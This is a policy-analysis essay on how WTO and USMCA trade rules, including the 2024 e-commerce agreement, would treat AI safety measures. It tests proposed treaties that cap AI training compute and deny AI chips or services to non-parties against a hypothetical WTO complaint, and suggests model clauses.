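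### What the Agreement on Electronic Commerce contains

The remaining participants settled a text on 26 July 2024. The Agreement on Electronic Commerce covers electronic signatures and contracts, invoices, customs forms, payments, consumer protection, spam, cybersecurity and telecommunications, and permanently bans customs duties on electronic transmissions. It has no article on source code, data flows or the location of servers. In the WTO's *Joint Statement Initiative on Electronic Commerce* (2024), the participants acknowledged leaving out some important issues and said they would discuss them in future negotiations. Nine participants in the talks, including the United States, Brazil, Indonesia and Türkiye, did not endorse the text.

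A government can therefore demand an AI developer's source code without breaching the new agreement, though Japan and Singapore must still respect the source code clauses in their other agreements. The parties must review the new agreement within two years of its entry into force and may then negotiate on any subject, so they could still add a source code clause. The existing exceptions would apply to that clause unless the parties changed them.

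| Exception | Where the wording comes from | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| General (Article 22) | GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV | The measure must have the required link to a listed aim and satisfy the chapeau |
| Security (Article 23) | GATT Article XXI and its GATS counterpart | The measure must fall into a listed category |
| Financial prudence (Article 24) | GATS annex on financial services | The government may not use the measure to avoid its commitments |
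| Personal data (Article 25) | New | The law must allow data transfers under generally applicable conditions |
| Indigenous peoples (Article 26) | TPP exception for New Zealand's measures in favour of Māori | The measure may not be arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection |

These provisions appear in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). Article 3 is a savings clause for the WTO agreements, and a footnote applies it to the last two exceptions in the table. A privacy law that Article 25 excuses could therefore still breach GATS, in which case the government would also need a GATS exception.

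### Whether the exceptions are too narrow for AI

Bot Populi, a website that covers digital policy from the viewpoint of developing countries, calls the security exception extremely limited. It argues that governments should be free to regulate military AI, protect critical infrastructure that uses AI, and make agreements that prevent cascading and catastrophic failures. The WTO wording is slightly broader than this criticism suggests, because it also covers emergencies in international relations. But the criticism is sound for precautions against AI accidents, which fit the listed categories poorly.

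Bot Populi also objects to the exception for financial prudence, because the agreement bars governments from using it to avoid their obligations. On its reading, the exception permits only what the agreement already allows. A panel would more likely treat the condition as a safeguard against pretexts, much like the chapeau, because Bot Populi's reading would leave the exception with no effect.

The rules on electronic authentication are a more concrete test. Suppose a government bans online sellers from accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity because AI can imitate voices. Under Article 5, a government may not stop the parties to a transaction from choosing their own authentication method. It may set performance standards for a particular category of transactions, so it could require authentication for high-value sales to meet a standard that voice recognition fails. Bot Populi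 argues that standards and certification may not always be enough. If it is right, the government would have to defend a ban under the general exceptions, perhaps as a measure against fraud, and show that a standard would be inadequate.

Industry complains that the exceptions in the WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce are too wide. CCIA, an industry association, calls the personal data exception "highly problematic" in *Implications of the Privacy Exception in the WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2024) because it would let countries restrict data flows. A defender of the present text could add that its general exceptions already cover human life and public morals. Many of its duties also only require governments to "endeavour" to do something, so an AI safety rule might not breach them and would then need no exception.

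That reply is persuasive for the agreement as it stands. It would fail if the parties later added a source code clause and left the exceptions unchanged, because a government that wanted to audit code before release would have to pass the necessity test, which most defences fail. The parties would also find a ruling harder to escape than at the WTO, because the agreement's interim arrangements send appeals to arbitrators from the same pool that the substitute WTO appeal system uses and bar appeals to the defunct Appellate Body.

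The personal data exception could be a model for avoiding this problem. It begins "Nothing in this Agreement shall prevent a Party" from protecting personal data, and it has no necessity test or chapeau. Negotiators could write a similar exception for access to the code, algorithms and weights of AI systems for safety assessment, on the condition that the law requiring access protects trade secrets and applies equally to domestic developers. A panel can check both conditions without deciding how dangerous the system is. If the exception still proved inadequate, a government could leave the agreement on 60 days' notice, which is quick for a trade treaty.

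### The ministerial failure of March 2026

In 1998, WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. They renewed this moratorium about every two years but never settled what it covered. It probably included downloaded books and perhaps streamed films, according to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*. By the same reasoning, it may have included a downloaded AI model.

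At the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, the United States led the push for a permanent moratorium. Several developing countries refused, to keep their policy options open. A compromise draft offered an extension of four to six years. Brazil led the call for a shorter period with a review, citing the uncertain effects of AI and 3D printing, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*. Its argument was precautionary in a broad sense, though it concerned tax powers rather than safety. Ministers ran out of time, and the moratorium lapsed. They had made formal adoption of a WTO reform plan conditional on agreement about the moratorium, so the plan was not adopted either.

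The moratorium's lapse does not impose duties, and many countries have promised in other agreements not to charge them. The moratorium also lapsed in 1999, and members restored it two years later. Law360 reported that the General Council again failed to reach a decision on it in October 2026. An industry representative quoted by The Nation Thailand sees a later pact among 19 members as a way forward, but she called the lack of a deal among all members deeply worrying.

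The power to tax downloads is of little use to a government worried about dangerous AI. A duty makes a model more expensive but does not stop a determined buyer from getting it, and a duty based on price might not apply to a free model.

Ministers at Yaoundé also failed to extend a second moratorium, on non-violation complaints under the WTO's intellectual property agreement, which some developing countries had linked to the first. This failure drew less notice but could matter more. Without the second moratorium, another WTO member might claim compensation over a law that required AI developers to show their code to inspectors, even if the law protected trade secrets and broke no intellectual property rule.

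### Applying the agreement without WTO approval

Adding an agreement between some WTO members to the WTO's rules requires a consensus of all members, which the participants in the Agreement on Electronic Commerce have not obtained. On 28 March 2026, 66 members announced that they would apply the agreement among themselves in the meantime. They account for about 70% of world trade, according to DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026). The group includes China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States, Brazil or India.

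The agreement enters into force 30 days after the 45th acceptance. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, so as few as 18 others could be enough. Participants are aiming for mid-2027, according to MLex's *WTO members target mid-2027 entry into force of e-commerce agreement* (2026). Switzerland is consulting on the agreement until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler's *WTO: New agreement on digital trade* (2026).

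The agreement's status is still disputed. In July the United States told the General Council that it is not a WTO agreement, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). India asked what gave the participants authority to use WTO institutions without consensus. Pakistan raised the same concern but did not object to the agreement's substance. In October the United States argued that the WTO's director-general had no authority to receive the acceptances, and the EU disagreed, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

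A group of states that wanted a treaty on dangerous AI could copy this approach, which lets willing governments proceed without a veto from others and gives them a working appeal system. But the agreement expressly creates no obligations for non-members. That matters a great deal for a treaty that restricts trade with non-members, although it matters little for rules on electronic signatures.

### Model weights in the USMCA review

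The USMCA's source code clause remains in force, and the three governments are reviewing the agreement. ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, lists an interpretation or side letter on source code and model weights as a possible result of the review in its *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*. It has found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal for the digital chapter in published government documents.

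A side letter could help or harm inspectors. If it only added weights to the list of protected items, regulators in Canada and Mexico could demand an American model's weights only for a specific inquiry, and would lose the broader power they probably have now. If it also stated that an "examination" includes a safety assessment before release, even when no one suspects a fault, it would settle the main doubt about Article 19.16. In return, developers could reasonably ask that inspectors examine the weights without taking a copy.

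## Draft treaties that would cut non-members off from AI chips

Some researchers have drafted treaties that would stop the most advanced AI development and deny AI chips to countries that don't join. No government has adopted one. The drafts' trade terms are specific enough to check against WTO law, but most of the drafters did not check them.

### The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed trade terms. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. They fear that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. They want to halt progress towards one until researchers know how to control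 it, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions of its technical body. The drafters accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

The draft limits how many computing operations a developer may use to train a model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | The developer's government reports it in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
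| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations | Banned |

The limit of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the drafters considered near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the limit.

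To enforce these limits, members would track the chips. Any group of connected chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Each member would register these clusters within 120 days and update the register every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, it would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The drafters consider this feasible because so few companies can make advanced chips or the equipment to produce them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

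Article VI sets the terms of trade.

| Goods | Sale to another member | Sale to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs consensus of the governing council | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Only with the technical body's authorisation |

The last row covers chips made with a 28-nanometre process or anything newer, which includes the processors in ordinary phones.

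*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a web version of the draft, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has nearly the same trade terms, but its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. According to the drafters' notes, the rules on equipment are the strictest because chips last only a few years, while a country that built a chip factory and then left the treaty could supply itself for much longer. The drafters also regard the right to own AI chips as a reason to join. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, though the notes mention banning that too.

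Scher and colleagues cite nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, Cold War embargoes and the American chip controls as precedents for refusing sales. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules are the closest precedent for theirs, but they mention the protocol only as an example of a treaty that led Congress to restrict private industry. The web version mentions GATT once, in a footnote about how long treaties last, and they say they are "not well-versed in international law".

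That version also lets members sabotage or destroy AI hardware as a last resort, normally after trying trade restrictions and other sanctions. A WTO ruling could still matter despite the possibility of military action, because members would deny chips to non-members from the start, including countries that had threatened nobody.

### Certified countries and the compute cap

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose restricting imports as well as exports. Their International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains "embody AI" from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries. To be certified, a country might have to adopt the same trade bans. Members would then enforce the standards by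 default, and would have to act together to avoid doing so. The standards might require a licence to train a model above 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the 2025 draft imposes its ban.

The proposal borrows from the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering. The last of these publicly lists countries with weak controls. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022, although Trager and colleagues note that its effect on money laundering itself is hard to assess.

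Taken literally, the import ban would cover a washing machine whose designers had used an uncertified AI model. The machine would be identical to those from certified countries, so the ban would probably breach most-favoured-nation treatment, and customs officers could not tell which machines it covered. The Montreal Protocol's parties decided not to restrict circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, which posed a similar problem. A ban limited to AI products and services would be easier to enforce and to defend.

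Trager and colleagues analyse WTO law in an appendix and conclude that the restrictions are, at first sight, compatible with it. They rely on the general exceptions, the security exceptions and the TBT Agreement. They expect a panel to accept that protecting life is important, and think controls based on agreed international standards would probably pass the necessity test "as long as they are effective at mitigating risks from AI".

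This seems optimistic. Recent defences have failed at the necessity stage on effectiveness, and the appendix leaves effectiveness to the design of the controls. The appendix mentions the chapeau's conditions but does not apply them to a scheme that favours certified countries. An international standard would help under the TBT Agreement, but not with an AI model in the cloud. The agreement recognises only standards from bodies open to all WTO members, so standards set by a small group of allies, which the paper suggests as a possible first step, would not qualify.

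An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), had no special trade terms for non-parties. It proposed banning AI systems above 10²⁴ operations and regulating those above 10²¹, and would have entered into force 60 days after only two countries had ratified it. The draft does not mention WTO law, but it had less need of a defence under that law than its successors do. Parties would have banned the development, transfer, possession and use of the largest systems for everyone, including themselves, so they would not have favoured one another. Under the 2025 draft, by contrast, members could keep buying chips that they denied to others.

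### A ban by forty states on chip exports

Suppose forty WTO members, including those that make nearly all advanced chips, conclude a treaty based on these proposals. They ban training above 10²⁴ operations and open their data centres to inspectors. They also stop exporting AI chips to non-parties and stop importing AI services from countries without certification, which only parties can obtain.

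One WTO member outside the treaty has several data centres and a company that sells access to its AI model abroad. The member's own law sets the same training limit as the treaty, but it has not joined because its armed forces use one of the data centres and it does not want foreign inspectors there. It brings WTO complaints about both bans.

The complaining state can easily prove, mostly from the treaty's text, that the export ban is a breach. The ban is a quantitative restriction under GATT Article XI, and it denies MFN treatment because the same chips may go to any party to the treaty. It also breaches Article XIII, which requires governments to apply such restrictions to all countries alike.

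The forty states would then plead the general exception for protecting human life. Their evidence would consist mainly of expert opinion, such as a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues. In it, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. The asbestos ruling lets a government rely on a respected minority of scientists, but the disease caused by asbestos was well documented. A panel could accept that protecting human life is of the highest importance and still doubt that the danger from AI is real.

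If the panel accepted the danger, the forty states could make a fairly good case that the ban helps prevent it. On the drafters' figures, 16 H100 chips would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while 1,600 chips, costing perhaps $50 million, could do it in about a week. Large training runs therefore depend on large purchases, and the forty states control most of the supply. This is better evidence than most precautionary restrictions have, though it would weaken if a non-party began making its own chips or if better methods reduced the operations developers need. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year.

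The complaining state would propose less restrictive alternatives, perhaps allowing sales on condition that the chips contain a mechanism to report or block large training runs. The forty states could answer that no sufficiently secure mechanism exists, since Scher and colleagues expect one to take two to five years to develop. An alternative that exists only in theory does not count, but the states could no longer give this answer once the mechanism worked.

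A ban on small sales is harder to justify. The treaty lets anyone in a member country own a few unmonitored chips, so a panel would ask why a university in the complaining state may not buy eight. The forty states could reply that they cannot monitor sales abroad, so a buyer there might combine many small purchases. Limiting each country's annual purchases and requiring a certificate from the end user would address most of that concern. A complete ban on chip exports is therefore probably broader than necessary, but a ban on exporting large quantities might be upheld.

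Even a narrower ban would be hard to defend under the chapeau, because it depends on membership alone. The complaining state observes the same limit as the parties, and the tyres ruling shows that a treaty obligation does not by itself justify treating that state worse. The forty states could reasonably reply that without inspections nobody can know whether the state observes the limit. But that reply justifies requiring inspections rather than membership, and the forty states would probably lose on this point because the treaty gives the state no way to prove its compliance except by joining.

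The security exception would not justify the whole ban. The parties could refuse chips for a data centre that a non-member's armed forces use, because those chips would supply a military establishment. They could hardly extend this argument to every university and company in that country. They also cannot cite an existing emergency in international relations, since they impose the ban to prevent one.

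### A ban by forty states on uncertified AI services

The second ban falls under GATS. It breaches most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment because suppliers from certified countries keep their access. It is also a zero quota, which breaks the market-access commitments of any party that opened computer services without limits in the 1990s. Other parties may have made no commitment that the ban would break, because the forty schedules differ.

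GATS Article VII may help a government defend against the MFN claim. It allows a government to recognise licences, certifications or "requirements met" in particular countries when it applies its own standards to service suppliers. The government must give other countries an adequate chance to negotiate similar recognition or, if it acted alone, to show that their requirements deserve it. It may not use recognition to discriminate. A certification scheme could probably fit this article if it were open to non-parties, but the scheme in this example is closed to them.

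The forty states would again invoke the protection of life, but they would find it harder to prove that a ban was necessary for the model than for chips. The complaining state's current model might be harmless to its users. The treaty addresses the danger from what the company might train next, and banning the current model would affect future training only by reducing the company's income and putting pressure on its government.

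In the shrimp dispute, the United States successfully used an import ban to influence practices abroad, but it relied on the natural resources exception, which GATS lacks. The forty states would have to show that their ban was "necessary". Their case would be stronger if the model itself was dangerous, for instance because testers had found it could help people make a biological weapon.

The complaining state would also propose certifying companies instead of countries. If its AI company let independent auditors examine its training records, the forty states would get much of the assurance they wanted without excluding the company. In 1998 the Appellate Body objected that the United States had refused shrimp caught with turtle excluder devices merely because the shrimp came from uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues prefer to certify countries partly because domestic regulators can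 then inspect companies without revealing the companies' secrets to foreigners. That is a good reason to certify countries as a general rule, but it does not justify refusing a company that is willing to risk exposing its secrets.

The chapeau raises the same problem here as it does for the chip ban. The security exception is even less useful, since the forty states are buying a civilian service and not supplying a military. The chip ban is the easier of the two measures to defend because it directly restricts the means of building a dangerous system.

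### Five model clauses

The forty states could reduce these risks in five ways, some of which can be combined, when they write the treaty or soon afterwards.

| Remedy | Possible wording | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict clause | "Between the parties, this treaty prevails over the WTO agreements. No party shall bring a WTO complaint against a measure that this treaty requires." | The forty parties |
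| Waiver | "Until 31 December 2031, GATT Articles I, XI and XIII and GATS Articles II, XVI and XVII shall not prevent measures that the treaty requires against states that do not observe its limits." | Three-fourths of WTO members, and in practice every member present |
| Equal treatment | "A party shall treat a non-party as a party for purposes of trade if inspectors confirm that it observes the limits. The inspectors shall hear the non-party and give written reasons within 90 days." | The forty parties |
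| Security Council resolution | "Acting under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council decides that all states shall prevent the supply of listed chips to facilities that inspectors cannot verify." | Nine of the Council's 15 members, with no veto |
| Sunset and review | "The trade bans expire after five years. The parties may renew them for two years after publishing reasons why a less restrictive measure would not suffice." | The forty parties |

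The conflict clause would not stop the complaint in the example, because the complaining state never accepted the treaty. Among the parties, the promise not to sue is more useful than the statement that the treaty prevails, because a WTO panel would probably disregard the statement.

A waiver would stop most claims by the complaining state, but it is the hardest of the five to obtain unless it hurts few countries. If members voted, the forty parties would need 85 more votes to reach 125, many of them from countries that could not buy chips. The draft wording covers only states that ignore the limits, which should win over some of those countries, but it would not protect a ban on a country that complied.

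Treating non-parties that comply the same as parties, as the Montreal Protocol also does, addresses the main weakness of both bans and needs no outsider's consent. The procedure for deciding who complies matters as much. In the 1998 shrimp ruling, the Appellate Body criticised the United States for giving countries no formal chance to be heard and no written reasons when it refused to certify them. A council on which two governments held vetoes would invite the same criticism, so independent inspectors should decide which non-parties comply.

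The clause could discourage countries from joining if they could get the same chips without joining. That may not matter much, since the treaty's purpose is to limit training, and a country that accepts the limits and inspections helps do that even as a non-party. A more serious problem is that a non-party could buy thousands of chips and then expel the inspectors. Under the web version of the 2025 draft, a member that leaves must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The forty states could fairly ask a non-party to sign a binding undertaking with the same terms before selling it any chips.

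Equal treatment would also help with Taiwan, which belongs to the WTO but probably could not join the treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one that lets international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Without such a clause, the treaty might require members to stop selling chipmaking equipment to Taiwan, where most AI chips are made.

Inspectors could use less intrusive methods at a military data centre. The 2025 draft already allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. If the treaty offered the complaining state the same terms, that state would lose its stated reason for staying out. If it still refused to join, the forty states could show that the two sides' conditions differed.

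A binding Security Council resolution would give the chip ban the strongest protection, because the security exception covers action that the UN Charter requires. It would also oblige non-parties to stop supplying the chips, which no treaty could do. The veto is usually a decisive obstacle, but the 2025 draft assumes that the United States and China already agree, so supporters would still have to persuade Britain, France and Russia. The web version of the draft nevertheless gives the Council no part in the trade bans and lists an appeal to it among the steps to try before using force. A resolution worded like the one in the table would not protect the ban on AI services, which would need a separate paragraph in the resolution.

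The sunset clause would support the other defences, though it is not a defence in itself. A waiver needs an end date anyway, and regular reviews would help show that the bans remained necessary, particularly once secure monitoring mechanisms for chips became available.

Treaties rarely provide the criteria that reviews need. Finke found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its aim. He compares possible conditions for relaxing limits on AI by how accurately they track the danger, how easily governments can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have precedents. A fixed date is easy to verify but does not track the danger. Progress in safety research tracks it better but is harder to measure. A period without AI accidents is easy to check, but someone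 who wanted to keep the limits could cause one deliberately.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. This suits trade law reasonably well because it commits governments to explaining what would make a restriction unnecessary. But for the trade bans, verifiability should probably count for more than it does in Finke's ranking, where it comes third, because a panel could much more easily assess a published test that any country can pass than a general judgement that AI has become safe.

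He would also let a party leave on four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The short notice period protects members if an outsider suddenly catches up, but it weakens their defence under the chapeau. The forty states justify favouring one another by pointing to commitments that outsiders have not made, and a commitment that a party can drop in four months does little to justify that treatment. The duty to surrender chips on leaving would restore most of the defence's strength.

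Negotiators should therefore start by putting equal treatment, the review clause and the promise not to sue into the treaty. They could then seek a Security Council resolution, or a waiver if the Council is deadlocked.

### Whether states have a duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states have a precautionary duty to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction, and that this duty helps protect them from trade claims. If this argument is right, the forty states could tell a panel that they were meeting a legal duty, not just pursuing a policy.

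The argument has an advantage over relying on the treaty itself, because a general principle of international law would bind every WTO member. The panel in the GM crops case would only take account of outside rules that bound all members, and a treaty among forty states does not. A panel that accepted the principle could use it to interpret vague words such as "necessary" or "unjustifiable", and might then be readier to accept a restriction based on incomplete evidence.

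However, WTO panels and the Appellate Body have twice declined to decide whether precaution is such a principle, and the forty states would be asking them to apply it to a danger that experts dispute. The security exception would not help either, because it covers duties under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security, not duties derived from human rights.

Even if states accepted the duty, it would not resolve the complaints in the example. It might require the forty states to act on dangerous AI, but it would not require them to refuse eight chips to a university or exclude a company that accepts audits. The complaining state would have the same duty and could cite its own training limit as proof of compliance. The argument is therefore more useful for showing that the treaty has a legitimate aim than for defending its discrimination. It would help for the forty states to state in the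 operative text that they adopt the limits to protect the right to life, but they would still need the equal treatment clause.

### Objections and replies

Critics could call the treaty disguised protectionism. The forty states include the main chip producers, and an import ban would protect their AI companies from foreign competition. Those companies could also keep using the large models they already had, while nobody could lawfully train new models to compete with them. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025.

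The parties could reply that the training limit hurts their own leading companies most, since those companies had planned much larger models. A government that wanted to help its AI industry would be unlikely to stop it from advancing. This reply is good for the training limit but weaker for the import ban, which benefits the parties' companies without burdening them. The parties could help show that they are sincere by dropping the import ban for companies that pass an audit and by selling outsiders access to existing models on ordinary terms.

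The treaty could also harm poorer states. If the forty states copied the 2025 draft's rule on other advanced chips, a country outside the treaty would need permission to import processors for phones and ordinary computers. Joining could be a burden too, because a government would have to find and register its chips and monitor restricted research. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by experts convened by the China-based World Internet Conference, makes a related criticism of existing export controls, attributing them to a "zero-sum game mindset" that leaves countries less able and less willing to cooperate on AI safety.

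Joining should be little burden for most poor countries, because they have few large chip clusters to declare. Trager and colleagues propose that the international organisation monitor companies for governments that lack the staff, and that safe AI technologies be shared with those governments. Under the 2025 draft, governing council members pay the regular budget. These offers would be more convincing as firm obligations, but Miotti's draft only commits parties to collaborate in good faith on sharing the benefits. The rule on ordinary chips is hard to justify from any perspective, and the forty states would do better to leave it out.

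A third objection is that WTO law would be irrelevant if the great powers agreed. If the United States and China both enforced the chip ban, few governments would dare to complain, and neither power would give up a measure it thought was preventing human extinction. Scher and colleagues expect such a coalition to attract nearly every other country and to sanction those that hold out.

The objection is probably right about the two powers in an acute crisis. It is less convincing about the other 38 states, whose cooperation the ban needs. ASML's machines come from the EU, and another participant in the substitute appeal system could obtain a binding ruling against the EU. Parliaments would have to pass the export laws, and companies that lost sales would look for legal grounds to resist them. The equal treatment clause would also be useful even if no tribunal enforced it, because countries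 left outside a treaty they regard as unfair have more reason to smuggle chips or build their own. The forty states would then have to find out what those countries were doing with the chips.

### After the UN Secretary-General's call

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

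The UN General Assembly has set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference. Governments could use these bodies to compare evidence and agree on standards, but a treaty limiting training or trade would need separate negotiations.

Denying chips to non-members would be a difficult subject in those negotiations. The United States and China are both extending their own export controls, and China is challenging the American controls at the WTO. China might view a chip ban differently under the 2025 draft, because it would help run the ban instead of being its main target. The draft would require the United States to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres and accept a Chinese veto.

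A framework like the one Guterres proposed would not have to restrict trade, but its independent oversight could help states that later wanted to. Inspectors who answered to the UN could certify a country's limits on AI whether or not it had joined a particular treaty, and exporters could then base their decisions on the certificate rather than on membership.
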